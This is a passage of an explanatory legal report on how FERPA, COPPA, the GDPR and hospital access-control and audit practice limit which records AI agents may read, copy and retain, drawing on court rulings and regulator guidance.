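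If the agent's note is an education record, the parent or student who holds the FERPA rights may inspect it. The school has at most 45 days to comply and must answer reasonable requests to explain the record. It could struggle to explain a risk label if neither the adviser nor the supplier can say why the model produced it. The school also may not destroy a record while a request to see it is outstanding, so a system that deletes memories automatically needs a way to pause deletion. Where a record covers several students, each family may see only the information about its own child, so the school would need to remove the other students' information from an agent's ranked list of struggling students before a family inspected it.

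The family may ask the school to correct a record that is inaccurate, misleading or in violation of the student's privacy rights. If the school refuses, the family can have a hearing before someone with no direct interest in the outcome. Schools and courts have generally treated this as a right to fix recording errors, not to dispute grades or other academic judgements. So a student could probably correct a note that he failed a course he passed. It is less clear whether he could remove the label "high risk of dropping out", which is partly a prediction, but he could challenge false facts behind it.

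A student who loses a hearing over the content of his record may add a statement to it. The school must keep the statement with the contested part and disclose both whenever it discloses that part. A search could break this rule by returning a contested risk label without the student's reply stored two paragraphs below, so the software would have to treat the two as a single item. Correcting the main file may not be enough if the agent has already copied the error into its memory or a later summary.

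#### Notes in their maker's sole possession

FERPA does not cover records that stay in the sole possession of their maker, serve only as a personal memory aid and are not accessible to anyone else except a temporary substitute. A counsellor's private notebook is the usual example. An agent's notes rarely qualify, because the statute refers to records of school personnel and an agent is not one of them. If a counsellor dictates the notes to an agent, she is arguably their maker, but the supplier's systems hold a copy and its staff may be able to read it.

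A counsellor would have a better case if she kept her notes on an encrypted laptop and used a model that runs on the same machine. Her case would fail once a colleague's agent could retrieve the notes.

FERPA's definition of education records excludes treatment records that doctors, psychologists and similar professionals make about adult or college students, provided that only the people giving the treatment receive them. A college that connects its counselling centre's notes to the advising agent risks turning them into education records. The college would also struggle to find an educational interest that justified the connection.

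In *When AI Is FERPA-Compliant — and When It Is Not*, Barnes (2026) argues that compliance in higher education depends on whether an AI system creates or maintains student records. That question is useful for inspection and correction, but compliance also depends on disclosure. Sending a transcript to a supplier is a disclosure even if the supplier keeps nothing, so the college still needs consent or an exception.

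### What federal guidance, state laws and COPPA add

In a July 2025 letter, the Department of Education told grant recipients that they could spend federal money on AI, including AI tutoring and advising, as long as the systems complied with privacy laws such as FERPA. The letter didn't specify which records an agent may open for which task, so the advice above about tools, memory and statements in the file is inferred from rules written for people and conventional contractors.

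In *Strengthening Federal Requirements for AI-Related Student Data Privacy and Governance*, a January policy memo to the Department, Langevine (2026) proposes binding guidance and funding conditions that would limit the collection, use and sharing of student data for AI beyond core educational functions. In written testimony to the House education committee, Venzke urged Congress to support states' and schools' work on AI.

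Many states go further than FERPA, and their laws often bind suppliers directly. California's 2014 student privacy law bars companies that run online services for schools from selling pupils' information, using it for targeted advertising or building profiles for non-school purposes. New York's Education Law 2-d requires contractors to limit internal access to people with legitimate educational interests, and to use the records only for purposes the contract authorises. A company that supplies an agent to a New York school must therefore limit its own staff's access as well as the agent's.

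The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) restricts online services that collect personal information from children under 13. It matters mainly for agents that pupils use themselves, such as a homework tutor, because an agent that helps staff read existing files doesn't collect anything from a child. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces COPPA. The agency says a school can consent on parents' behalf only for educational purposes, and only after the service tells the school what data it collects and how it uses that data.

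The FTC's 2025 amendments to the COPPA rule bar companies from keeping children's data indefinitely and require a written retention policy. The FTC also stated that companies need separate parental consent to give children's data to a third party to train AI, because this isn't integral to a service. The FTC put off new provisions on school consent because the Department of Education was planning changes to FERPA.

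Some limits now come from agreements with teachers' unions. In September 2026, Microsoft joined other technology companies in accepting a national teachers' union's rules for data contracts (Sparks, 2026, *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*). Anthropic signed a student privacy agreement in November. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, hopes such safeguards will one day be "embedded in law" (Modan, 2026, *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions*). Until then, a school that wants to rely on these promises should put them in its own contract.

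### Who enforces the limits

A student can't sue a college under FERPA for letting an agent read too much. In *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002), a student who hoped to become a teacher sued after a university employee told the state's teacher certification office about an allegation of sexual misconduct against him. A jury awarded him damages partly for the FERPA violation, but the Supreme Court held that FERPA's disclosure provisions create no individual rights that a person can enforce by suing, because they instruct the Secretary of Education not to fund institutions with a prohibited policy or practice. Enforcement therefore falls mainly to the Department of Education's Student Privacy Policy Office, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)* explains.

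A parent or adult student can complain to that office within 180 days of when they learned, or should have learned, of a violation. The complaint must allege specific facts. That requirement is a serious obstacle with agents, because a student is unlikely to discover that an advising agent opened his disciplinary file, and FERPA doesn't require the college to log it.

If the office finds a violation, it must first give the school time to comply voluntarily. After that, the Department can withhold payments, seek a cease and desist order or end the school's eligibility for funds. The regulations also require a school to deny a company access to its student records for at least five years if the company improperly rediscloses them. This ban doesn't apply to a company that only reads more records than it needs. If an advising company's agent opened irrelevant files, the college would be answerable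 for its access controls, but the company might face no FERPA penalty.

The Department and the Justice Department have become much more active lately, but mostly on a different part of the law, in cases that accuse schools of hiding records from parents. According to the California finding, about $4.8 billion in federal money remained available to the state's education department. In September 2026 the Justice Department (2026) filed what it called a "first-of-its-kind" lawsuit against the public schools of Kansas City, Kansas, over their guidance on transgender students. In the announcement of the lawsuit, Education Secretary Linda McMahon said that FERPA had gone unenforced for decades.

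The Justice Department has since issued a legal opinion that schools must give parents records about a child's gender identity on request. The opinion isn't binding, according to *Justice Department says schools must share gender identity records with parents* (Lumpkin, 2026). California argues that FERPA requires schools to disclose only education records, and only when parents ask, and that there is no evidence of schools refusing such requests. Although the dispute doesn't concern AI, it means that a school now takes a larger risk if its agent keeps notes that parents can't see than if its agent reads a few files too many.

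#### The FTC's cases against Edmodo and Illuminate

The FTC has come closer to enforcing a limit on how much data a company collects. Its case against Edmodo, an online classroom platform, covered collection, use and retention. Edmodo collected names, email addresses, birth dates, phone numbers and device identifiers. The complaint alleged that this was far more than education required, according to THE Journal's *FTC Suit Against Edmodo is a Warning Shot for Ed Tech* (2023). The FTC also said that Edmodo used children's information for advertising, left teachers to obtain parents' consent without telling them what they needed to know, and kept data indefinitely until at least 2020.

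The FTC's 2023 order against Edmodo included a $6 million penalty, which the agency suspended because the company couldn't pay. It also barred Edmodo from requiring children to give more information than an activity reasonably needs, a first for an FTC order. Edmodo had to delete models and algorithms it had developed with children's data collected without proper consent. An AI supplier may find this requirement worse than a fine, since it could lose the product along with the data.

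Illuminate Education, which sells software for managing student information, had a data breach. The FTC alleged in its 2025 complaint that in December 2021 a hacker used the credentials of an employee who had left three and a half years earlier to reach the data of 10.1 million students. The data included health-related information. The alleged failures include weak access controls, plain-text storage until at least January 2022 and, until at least March 2022, no procedure for finding and deleting data the company no longer needed (Federal Register, 2025). Someone can misuse an agent's delegated credentials in the same way if nobody revokes them when a project ends.

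The proposed order required Illuminate to delete unneeded data and follow a public retention schedule. After public comments, the FTC finalised a stricter version in June 2026. It bars the company from collecting, processing or maintaining personal data that isn't reasonably necessary to provide the products or services its customers request. EPIC describes its request for stronger limits of this kind in *FTC Finalizes Settlement with Illuminate Education* (2026).

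That wording is close to a minimum necessary rule for student data, and because it covers processing, it would apply to an agent that reads files it doesn't need. But the order binds only Illuminate, and it settled a case about a breach, not AI. The FTC imposed no fine, whereas California, Connecticut and New York had already obtained $5.1 million from Illuminate under their own laws in November 2025. *FTC's Proposed Consent Order with Illuminate Education* (Marashlian) draws this contrast and also points to the more detailed requirements in the state settlements.

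## What do the GDPR's purpose and minimisation principles require of an agent?

The GDPR requires an organisation to decide what an agent is for before the agent opens a record. That purpose limits how much data the agent may use, how long the organisation may keep the data and what else it may do with it. These limits are broader than those in HIPAA and FERPA because they cover every operation on personal data, including viewing it, and have no general exception for doctors or teachers. HIPAA exempts requests that providers make for treatment purposes from its minimum necessary standard, and FERPA mainly governs disclosure.

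Suppose a university in Dublin uses an agent to handle requests for coursework extensions. A student writes that she has been ill and attaches a doctor's certificate. The agent reads her message, looks up the deadline and the university's rules, and drafts a decision for a member of staff to approve.

### Purpose, amount and time

Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR requires a purpose to be specified, explicit and legitimate. Under the case law of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the organisation must identify the purpose by the time it collects the data and state it clearly, and the purpose must be one for which the GDPR allows processing. "Deciding on requests for coursework extensions" easily meets these conditions. Any later use of the data must be compatible with that purpose.

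Data minimisation, in Article 5(1)(c), requires data to be adequate for the purpose as well as limited to it. Giving an agent too little data or too much can therefore breach the principle. For example, an agent that can't see the student's standing disability arrangement may wrongly recommend refusing her. Her exam marks are irrelevant to whether she was ill. The dates on the certificate are necessary, but the diagnosis usually isn't.

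The AEPD applies this principle to each operation within a task and to the task as a whole. In its example, an agent that answers emails needs the recipient's name to send a reply but not to check the reply's grammar, and it has no reason to analyse the text when sending it. Software can separate these operations with little effort, although few people would divide a clerk's work this finely.

Article 5(1)(e), on storage limitation, lets an organisation keep data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose requires, with exceptions for archiving, research and statistics. Article 5(2) requires the organisation to be able to demonstrate compliance with all these principles. For agents, this requirement is in tension with limits on keeping data, because the obvious evidence is a detailed log, which also contains personal data. The AEPD suggests that a component shared by several kinds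 of work, such as the language model, should record only where requests came from and their type. The organisation can then keep a separate, fuller log for each kind of work, under that work's own rules.

The organisation also needs a legal basis under Article 6, such as a contract, a public task or consent. According to the AEPD, an agent that replaces a clerk and consults the same sources needs no new legal basis, because the processing hasn't changed. An agent that reads more than the clerk did needs a basis for the extra reading.

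### Reusing data and keeping copies

Suppose the university later wants to use the extension requests to predict which students will drop out. Unless the students have consented or a suitable law provides for it, the university has to check whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one. Under Article 6(4), it must consider at least the link between the purposes, the context in which it collected the data, the nature of the data, the possible consequences for the students, and safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).

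The two purposes have some link, since both concern students in difficulty. But a student who sends a doctor's certificate to get four extra days is unlikely to expect it to be used in a risk model, and the certificate is health data. The result could be an offer of help or a mark against the student. Using the certificates in the model therefore looks incompatible with the original purpose. The university would have a better case if it used only the number of requests, replaced names with codes until someone needed to act, and used the result only to offer help. Both judgements are inferences from the five factors, which the regulation doesn't weight or rank.

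According to the GDPR's preamble, the organisation needs no separate legal basis for a new purpose that is compatible with the original one. The AEPD points out that the organisation must still tell people about the new purpose before it starts using their data for it.

The leading case on copies of personal data is the CJEU's *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022). After a server failure, Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database in April 2018. It fixed the fault but did not delete the database. In September 2019 an "ethical hacker" accessed the company's data on around 322,000 people and sent Digi a line from the test database as proof. Digi rewarded him, deleted the database and reported the breach. The Hungarian data protection authority fined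 it 100 million forints, about €248,000. According to the law firm Bird & Bird's article *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, the authority found that the failure to delete the database had directly allowed the breach.

The CJEU held that copying data into a new database is "further processing", whatever the reason for it. Compatibility matters only if the new purpose differs from the original one. Digi argued that it didn't, because the copy kept subscribers' data accessible until the errors were fixed. The authority said that testing was a separate purpose. Working from the Hungarian court's account, the CJEU compared testing and error correction with the original purpose, which was to conclude and perform subscription contracts. It found a specific link, since errors in the database could harm the service customers were paying for, and it thought customers would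 expect such repairs. Nothing suggested that the data were sensitive or that the copying itself had hurt anyone, though the Hungarian court had to check. So the principle of purpose limitation didn't rule out the copy.

The GDPR's storage limitation principle, however, forbids keeping a test database for longer than the tests and corrections require, even if the company may still hold the same data elsewhere. Digi said it had failed to delete the database through an oversight, but the CJEU called that argument irrelevant.

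An agent constantly copies data, so parts of the student's certificate could end up in a search index, a cache, a log and a summary saved to memory. *Digi* suggests that each stored copy is further processing. Most copies would probably be compatible with the original purpose, because the agent needs them to handle the request, but each needs its own deletion date. A university that forgot to delete the cache would be in Digi's position. It is less clear how the ruling applies to a context window that exists for a minute, although the GDPR's definition of processing is broad enough to cover it.

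### Combining everything about one person

*Digi* concerned one set of data in two places. Agents also raise the opposite problem, because they can combine many sets of data about one person in one place. The nearest ruling on this problem is the CJEU's *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (2024).

*EU court ruling considers how GDPR applies to social media networks*, a report by the law firm Pinsent Masons, describes a complaint by the privacy campaigner Max Schrems that Facebook had targeted advertising at him based on his sexual orientation. Schrems hadn't mentioned his orientation on Facebook, but he had at a public panel discussion. Facebook's owner, Meta, used cookies and similar tools to collect data about its users from other companies' websites and apps. Meta argued that it needed this processing to perform its contract with users, since advertising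 paid for the free service.

Austria's Supreme Court asked the CJEU whether data minimisation allowed a platform to combine and analyse for advertising all the personal data it held, with no limit of time or type, and the CJEU ruled that it did not. According to Pinsent Masons, the court reasoned that the platform, Meta, would have to limit the period of collection to what was strictly necessary for the purpose. Storing users' data indefinitely for advertising, or using all of it regardless of sensitivity, disproportionately interfered with their rights.

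The GDPR allows an organisation to process sensitive data that a person has "manifestly made public". In the second part of its ruling, the Court thought that Schrems might have done this by mentioning his sexual orientation at the panel discussion, but it left the Austrian court to decide. Even if he had, his statement didn't entitle Meta to process *other* data about his sexual orientation.

The ruling's phrase "without restriction as to time and without distinction as to type" fairly describes an agent that has a single search tool for a university's email, library records, disciplinary files and medical certificates. Applying the ruling to such an agent is an inference, and the analogy is imperfect. Meta was tracking people around the web to sell advertising, while the university's agent is responding to a student's own request, so a court would probably give the university more leeway.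 But the university would still have to explain why an extension request requires searching four years of email. It could avoid this problem by limiting the search to this term's messages about the course.

The second part matters for agents that can search the web. If a student talks about her depression on a podcast, the agent can't treat that as permission to look for more about it in the counselling service's records.

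### Does the agent need the field at all?

SNCF Connect required customers buying French rail tickets online to state whether they were "Monsieur" or "Madame". The association Mousse complained to the French data protection authority, which rejected the complaint in 2021. Mousse then took the case to France's Council of State, which referred it to the CJEU. The CJEU's press release, *GDPR and rail transport* (2025), summarises the judgment.

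The company used the titles to personalise its messages to customers. Under the GDPR, processing that relies on a contract must be "objectively indispensable" to performing that contract, and the CJEU found that addressing a passenger as "Madame" is not indispensable to carrying her by train. A generic greeting would be workable and less intrusive. Legitimate interests could also have justified the processing, but not if the company didn't tell customers what the interest was when it collected the titles, if the processing went beyond what was strictly necessary, or if customers' rights outweighed the interest, particularly where there was a risk of discrimination.

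The "objectively indispensable" test applies when the legal basis is a contract. A public university or hospital often relies on its public task instead, so it can't assume that exactly the same test applies. The argument about alternatives extends more easily to these bodies, because the Court treats data minimisation as an expression of proportionality, the general principle that a measure shouldn't go further than necessary.

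This suggests checking, for each field an agent would receive, whether the task would fail without it and whether something less revealing would do. The railway in *Mousse* used the title field to set the tone of its messages. People who build agents have a similar reason to include a good deal of data, because a reply that mentions the student's circumstances sounds kinder. After *Mousse*, that is a weak justification for giving the agent her diagnosis when it could work from "certificate valid, unfit for study 3 to 10 March".

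The test is harder to apply to an agent than to a web form, because a regulator can count the fields on a form, but an agent may fetch different fields for every request. The practical place to apply the test is the tool that fetches the data. If the tool returns only the certificate's validity and dates, the model never receives the diagnosis, whatever search it runs.

### Default settings, health data and instructions

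Article 25(2) requires organisations to process, by default, only the data necessary for each specific purpose. The duty covers how much data they collect, how extensively they process it, how long they store it and who can access it. An agent that can access every shared drive unless an administrator turns the access off reverses this default. The AEPD lists unnecessary data in an agent's "default memory" among the things to avoid. It also says that properly configured agents shouldn't rely on "brute force" in the volume of data to be effective.

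Article 9 prohibits processing health data and some other sensitive types of data unless an exception applies. An organisation also needs a legal basis under Article 6, and minimisation still applies. A hospital can usually rely on the exception for medical care, which requires a professional bound by secrecy to be responsible for the data. A university can't use that exception to decide on deadline extensions, so it needs another, such as explicit consent or a provision of national law.

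The ICO warns that explicit consent will be hard to obtain for agents unless people have a genuine choice, for example because the service also works without the sensitive data. The university could offer that choice by letting students send their certificates to a member of staff instead, as long as doing so doesn't delay or worsen the outcome.

An agent may also infer health data, such as a course of treatment from the hospital appointments in a student's calendar. The ICO expects organisations to assess in advance whether their agent could do this. If it could, they need a legal basis and an Article 9 condition for the inference, and must tell people that it may happen. Alternatively, they can use technical restrictions to prevent the agent from inferring or using such data. For an extensions agent, removing access to the calendar is much easier than justifying the inference.

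Under Article 28, a processor, such as the company that hosts the agent, may process personal data only on the controller's documented instructions, unless the law requires otherwise, and it needs the controller's authorisation to bring in another processor. Article 29 extends the rule about instructions to "any person" acting under the controller's or processor's authority, such as an employee. An agent isn't a person, so Article 29 doesn't bind it, and the university and its supplier have to build the instructions into the system.

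The university asked for extension requests to be handled, but it is debatable whether a search that the agent devised itself was "on instructions". Under the EDPB's guidelines on controllers and processors, a processor may choose details such as which software to use, but the controller must decide matters such as which types of data to process, about whom, for how long, and who has access. By that reasoning, "handle extension requests" is too vague an instruction if the supplier's design then determines which records the agent reads. Written instructions should name the types of data, the tools and the storage periods. A supplier that starts deciding the purposes itself counts as a controller for that processing under Article 28(10), with all of a controller's duties.

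The most likely example is a supplier using customers' data to retrain its model, a purpose the AEPD describes as unrelated to the original one. The AEPD also observes that online suppliers often change their terms unilaterally, so it wants controllers to review the terms throughout the life of the system, not only at purchase.

### What regulators have said about agents

One risk the ICO raises in its January 2026 report is that the open-ended nature of agents' tasks "makes it tempting to define data processing purposes too broadly", as WiredGov's *New ICO ‘Tech Futures’ report on agentic AI* puts it. The ICO says organisations should specify a purpose for each stage of developing and using an agent, because each stage involves different data. For the Dublin university, testing the agent on last year's requests, running it on this year's and studying its mistakes would be three stages, and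 real certificates may be necessary only for the second.

The organisations and experts the ICO consulted disagreed about what access agents should have. Many wanted users to choose at the outset which information and systems an agent could reach for a given purpose. Some suggested expanding access gradually, once the agent had proved reliable. Others preferred to give agents a wide variety of information from the start, arguing that context helps them learn and perform better. The ICO says an organisation must have a justifiable reason for each kind of access. The overview of its *Tech Futures* report lists connections to databases that the task doesn't need as one sign of a poorly implemented agent. But the ICO concedes that it is unclear which technical measures will let agents both achieve their goals and process data properly. It mentions careful choice of tools, masking of personal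 data and requests for human permission.

Spain's AEPD published its guidance a month later. Laura Pliauškaitė of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls the ICO's text a "concise commentary" and the AEPD the first European authority to issue such elaborate guidance (*Notes from the IAPP Europe*). The AEPD tells controllers to define, on a "need to know" basis, which services and data stores an agent may use for each processing activity, and to guarantee that the restriction works. It also wants them to separate an agent's memory by activity, and where necessary by case and user. Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* concludes that keeping data "just in case", or to "optimize performance", can clash with both purpose limitation and minimisation.

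In October 2026, the AEPD also told users of agents to grant "keys, not blank cheques", according to Hennis (2026) in *AI Agents Need Keys, Not Blank Cheques*.

The two regulators differ more in how much they ask for now than in substance. The ICO looks two to five years ahead, and much of its chapter reports others' views. The AEPD writes for organisations that are installing agents today and gives them a long list of measures. It is also more optimistic about what a well-designed agent can do for privacy, suggesting, for example, that an agent could use the sensitive data a task requires without human staff seeing it.

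There is less guidance at EU level. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for public consultation, covers private organisations that collect data from the internet to train models. It advises them to define precise collection criteria, filter out some categories of data beforehand and filter again afterwards. A hospital could sensibly apply the same steps to an agent's searches, but only by analogy, because the draft doesn't cover agents that read an institution's own records.

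The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, covers agentic AI in its *TechSonar Report 2025-2026* (2025). The series describes emerging technologies and their possible effects, and doesn't give compliance instructions. A newer edition covers "AI integration protocols", a topic closely related to the standards agents use to reach tools and data. For now, an institution in Germany or Ireland that wants detailed advice on agents will get most of it from the Spanish regulator, whose guidance doesn't bind German or Irish regulators.

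Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads the GDPR supervision of many large technology companies. On December 4, 2026 it published its *Statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model training* (2026). Several companies had planned to train their models on private messages obtained through agents or similar tools. The regulator told them that this does not comply with the GDPR, and secured commitments that they will not do it. It also pointed out that people who write to someone whose mailbox is connected to an agent are likely to have no idea that the agent may read their messages. The statement deals specifically with training, so it doesn't decide when an agent may read such messages to carry out a task.

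### Pending changes in the EU and the UK

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws, including the GDPR. Among other changes, it would confirm that organisations can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, and would add a limited exception for sensitive data that remain in an AI system despite efforts to keep them out. It would not change the wording of the minimisation principle. The amendments were still proposals in June 2026, when the EDPS and two German authorities arranged a debate about them, announced in the EDPS's *Newsletter 86*. They have no legal effect until the European Parliament and the Council adopt them, so an institution should design its agent to comply with the current GDPR and check the Official Journal before relying on any looser rule.

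A separate proposal, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", would amend the EU's AI Act. The January 2026 joint opinion in *Artificial intelligence*, the EDPB's list of its documents on the subject, is about that proposal, not the changes to the GDPR.

The UK has its own version of the GDPR, which is diverging from the EU's. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 moved the UK's compatibility test into a new article and added a list of purposes that automatically count as compatible, such as responding to an emergency or safeguarding a vulnerable person. An agent can therefore reuse data for these purposes more easily in the UK than in the EU, though it must still respect minimisation.

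The ICO says it will set out what it expects of agents as it develops a code of practice on AI and automated decision-making. Its January report described the code as future work, with an interim update on automated decisions and profiling due early in 2026. The report wasn't meant as formal guidance, so a UK institution should look for the current version of the code.

### Is "assist the user" a specified purpose?

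Many agents are general assistants. A lecturer might ask the same agent to draft a reference, find a room and summarise a student's file. The university would find it convenient to record a single purpose for all three tasks, "assisting staff with their work".

There is a reasonable case for defining an agent's purpose broadly, because nobody can list in advance everything that a lecturer will ask. The ICO accepts that it becomes harder to specify fully what a user wants as agents act more independently in less predictable settings. Some of those it consulted said that agents without enough data and tools would be of limited use. Universities have also long employed human assistants on vague terms, and a dean's secretary can open a letter without first checking it against a list of purposes. The law isn't meant to be rigid either. In *Digi*, the CJEU described the compatibility factors as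 a balance between predictability and "a degree of flexibility for the controller".

Under the minimisation principle, whether data is necessary depends on the purpose. When the purpose is as broad as assisting users, almost any record might help with something, so the principle excludes almost nothing. The flexibility in *Digi* doesn't help much, because a court can't judge whether a new use is compatible with the original purpose if that purpose already covered every use.

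"Assist the user" also refers to the wrong person. Purpose limitation protects the people whom the data describe, and here that is usually the student, not the lecturer. The student can't tell from those words whether her certificate will be used to get her an extension or turn up in a reference. *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013), from the EDPB's predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party, gives "improving users' experience" as an example of a purpose that is usually too vague. The opinion predates the GDPR, but the earlier law used nearly the same words, and "assist the user" is, if anything, vaguer. The IAPP's *Managing agents in the age of agentic AI* argues that agents need tighter purposes than chatbots do because an agent chooses its own steps towards an objective.

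The comparison with the dean's secretary doesn't hold up well either, because supporting the dean was the secretary's job, not the university's legal purpose for holding a medical certificate. The university held the certificate to decide on an extension, regardless of who opened the envelope. Similarly, the AEPD says that using an agent is not a purpose in itself and that one agent can serve several processing activities.

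So "assist the user" is probably not a specified purpose for an institution's agent that reads records about other people. This is an inference, since none of the three rulings concerned an agent. The university could keep its general assistant by writing down perhaps twenty purposes, each with its own data, and having the software match each request to one of them before it opens any records. Requests that match none would go to a person. Some legitimate requests would have to wait, and the university would have to keep the list up to date.

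Deciding how specific to make each purpose takes judgement. "Student administration" would let the extensions agent read nearly everything, while defining a new purpose for every email would be excessive. "Deciding on requests for coursework extensions" is narrow enough to show that the agent doesn't need exam marks, but still covers requests that nobody foresaw.

The broad purpose is easier to defend when someone connects an agent to their own mailbox and calendar, because the user is then the main person the data describes. The GDPR doesn't apply to what individuals do for purely personal or household reasons, but it still applies to the company that supplies the agent. The mailbox also contains many messages from other people.

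## How have hospitals limited staff access, and what have regulators punished?

Hospitals have spent decades building legal limits on access into their record systems. They generally give staff access according to role, and stricter systems also limit them to the records of patients they are treating. When those rules get in the way of care, staff can override them, and someone should check the access logs afterwards.

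### Access by role and by care relationship

Under role-based access, an administrator gives each user a role, such as ward nurse, pharmacist or billing clerk, and the role determines which kinds of information the user can open. A new ward nurse gets the same permissions as every other ward nurse and loses them all when the administrator removes the role. This takes little work to run, and it fits HIPAA's requirement to sort the workforce into classes and decide what information each class needs.

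But a role doesn't specify which patients' records someone needs. It can keep a billing clerk out of surgeons' notes, but a nurse whose role includes medication lists may be able to open the list of any patient in the hospital, including her neighbour. *Fact sheet 14*, Norwegian guidance on access control, treats roles alone as insufficient and ties access to an official need.

Stricter systems also check for a care relationship, a link between the user and the patient such as an admission to the nurse's ward, an appointment or a referral. Since 2001 Norway has required hospitals to base access to records on decisions about a patient's care. A decision to operate, for example, would give the surgical team access to the patient's record. Such rules come much closer to limiting access by purpose, because most proper reasons for opening a chart leave a record in the hospital's systems.

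Staff sometimes become involved in a patient's care before the hospital's systems record it, or without any record at all. For example, a patient collapses in a corridor, a surgeon phones a colleague in another department for advice, or a nurse covers a shift on a ward where the rota doesn't list her. Rostad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), argues that care is often too unpredictable for strict rules, and that in a crisis the availability of information takes precedence over privacy. Hospitals have a good reason to grant access when they are unsure, because a wrong refusal can hurt a patient within minutes, while the harm from a wrong permission is usually slower and harder to see.

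### Breaking the glass

The usual compromise is an override called "break the glass", named after fire alarms behind glass. A doctor who tries to open a record outside her normal access sees a warning, enters a reason and gets in at once, and the system logs the event. Under the Norwegian guidance, staff can grant themselves emergency access this way, but they should document the reason and the hospital should follow up each use.

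This only works if overrides are rare, since otherwise nobody has time to follow them up. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a Norwegian hospital record system that relied heavily on overrides. It found that staff used them too often, and in too many parts of the hospital, for them to count as exceptions. Auditing the log for misuse was infeasible because it was so large and the reasons staff gave were often uninformative.

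Norwegian hospital staff were more likely overriding access limits to do their jobs, because their ordinary permissions were too narrow, than snooping widely. Rostad's thesis supports this explanation, since its main conclusion is that access rules should follow care processes more closely. But frequent legitimate overrides also make snooping easier, because an improper lookup is hard to spot among thousands of proper ones with equally vague reasons.

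The study covers one record system from about twenty years ago, so we can't use it to estimate how often staff override controls today. Its lesson about design is less dated. If a hospital sets normal access too tightly, staff learn to click through the warning, and the hospital is left with wide access and a log that nobody can use.

The thesis proposes using the explicit and implicit information that hospitals already have about the process of care. For instance, a hospital could use its theatre schedule to give an anaesthetist access to the records of tomorrow's patients, so that she never needs the override for them. An AI agent's task could similarly determine which records it can access, an idea related to purpose-based access control in databases.

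### Reading the logs afterwards

A typical log entry shows which account opened which patient's record and when, but not why, so the reviewer has to work out the reason. Hospitals commonly check the log after a complaint, monitor access to famous patients' records, or review entries at random.

IMY, Sweden's data protection regulator, considers log checks ineffective unless the care provider gives reviewers guidelines on what may count as unauthorised access. Without guidelines, a reviewer who sees that a physiotherapist opened a maternity record has to guess whether that was normal.

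Newer methods try to find the reason for an access automatically. In *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011), Daniel Fabbri and Kristen LeFevre observed that the hospital's own database usually contains the reason. If Alice has an appointment with Dr Dave, that explains why he opened her record. Their software searched for common patterns of this kind and inferred which employees worked together. It could explain more than 94% of accesses in a log from the University of Michigan Health System.

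A reviewer can then concentrate on the rest, which is a big improvement on random sampling. But up to 6,000 of every 100,000 entries would remain, which is still a lot of work. The method also can't show that an explained access was entirely proper. For example, Dr Dave's appointment with Alice explains why he opened her record, but not why he read her old psychiatric notes.

Log review can also change how staff behave. In a trial at a large US academic medical centre, published in 2022, John Jiang, Nick Culbertson and Ge Bai followed 444 employees whom monitoring software had caught opening records without authorisation. About half received an email warning the same night. Only 2% of them did it again, compared with 40% of those who got no email. The email didn't restrict anyone's access, so its effect must have come from employees knowing that someone was watching.

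### What US regulators found wrong

In July 2011 the UCLA Health System agreed to pay $865,500 after two celebrity patients complained that employees had repeatedly looked at their records without a permissible reason. According to HHS's *Resolution Agreement*, the investigation found that unauthorised employees had also repeatedly looked at many other patients' records from 2005 to 2008. The law firm Hunton adds that UCLA had not punished the offenders or trained its employees on the HIPAA rules.

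The Los Angeles Times' *UCLA hospitals to pay $865,500 for breaches of celebrities’ privacy* (2011), however, reports that between 2005 and 2009 the hospitals repeatedly caught and fired employees for looking at the records of dozens of celebrities. Both accounts can be true if UCLA fired some people and overlooked others. The firings didn't stop the snooping. The settlement required new policies approved by the regulator, regular training, sanctions for offenders and an independent monitor for three years.

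HHS's *Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington settles breach that affected 419 people* (2023) describes how 23 security guards in the community hospital's emergency department used their own logins to open medical records without a job-related reason. They could see names, addresses, dates of birth, insurance information and some treatment notes. Role-based access should prevent this kind of snooping, because Thomson Reuters' *HHS Investigation of Snooping Security Guards Results in $240,000 Settlement* reports that the guards didn't need patient records for their jobs at all.

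The hospital reported the breach in February 2018. More than five years later it agreed to pay $240,000, or about $570 for each patient, and to accept two years of monitoring. HHS's *Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital Resolution Agreement and Corrective Action Plan* lists only one potential violation, a lack of reasonable policies and procedures under the Security Rule, and the hospital admitted no liability. HHS therefore didn't have to decide how much of a record a guard, or anyone else, may read.

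Only some of the controls in the corrective plan would suit an agent. Yakima had to deny access to any worker who hadn't signed a statement that they had read, understood and would follow the hospital's policies. An agent could easily produce such a statement, but it would be worthless. Other measures would restrict an agent as much as they would a guard. Yakima had to limit access to "persons or software programs" with access rights, and to address access between systems, for example by separating parts of its network.

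### What European courts and regulators found wrong

The applicant in *I v. Finland* (2008), the leading European case, was a nurse in the eye clinic of a public hospital and also a patient at the hospital because she had HIV. In 1992 she began to suspect that her colleagues knew about her diagnosis. Hospital staff had free access to the patient register at the time. When she later asked who had opened her file, the hospital could not tell her because its system kept only the five most recent consultations, recorded them by department instead of by person, and deleted them once the file went back to the archive.

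She lost her claim for damages in the Finnish courts because she couldn't prove that anyone had read the file improperly. The European Court of Human Rights thought this unfair, since the missing evidence was the hospital's fault. If the hospital had restricted the file to those treating her, or logged everyone who opened it, she would have been in a better position to prove her claim. The Court held that Finland had violated her right to respect for private life by failing to protect the file against unauthorised access. It awarded her about €13,800 in damages and €20,000 in costs.

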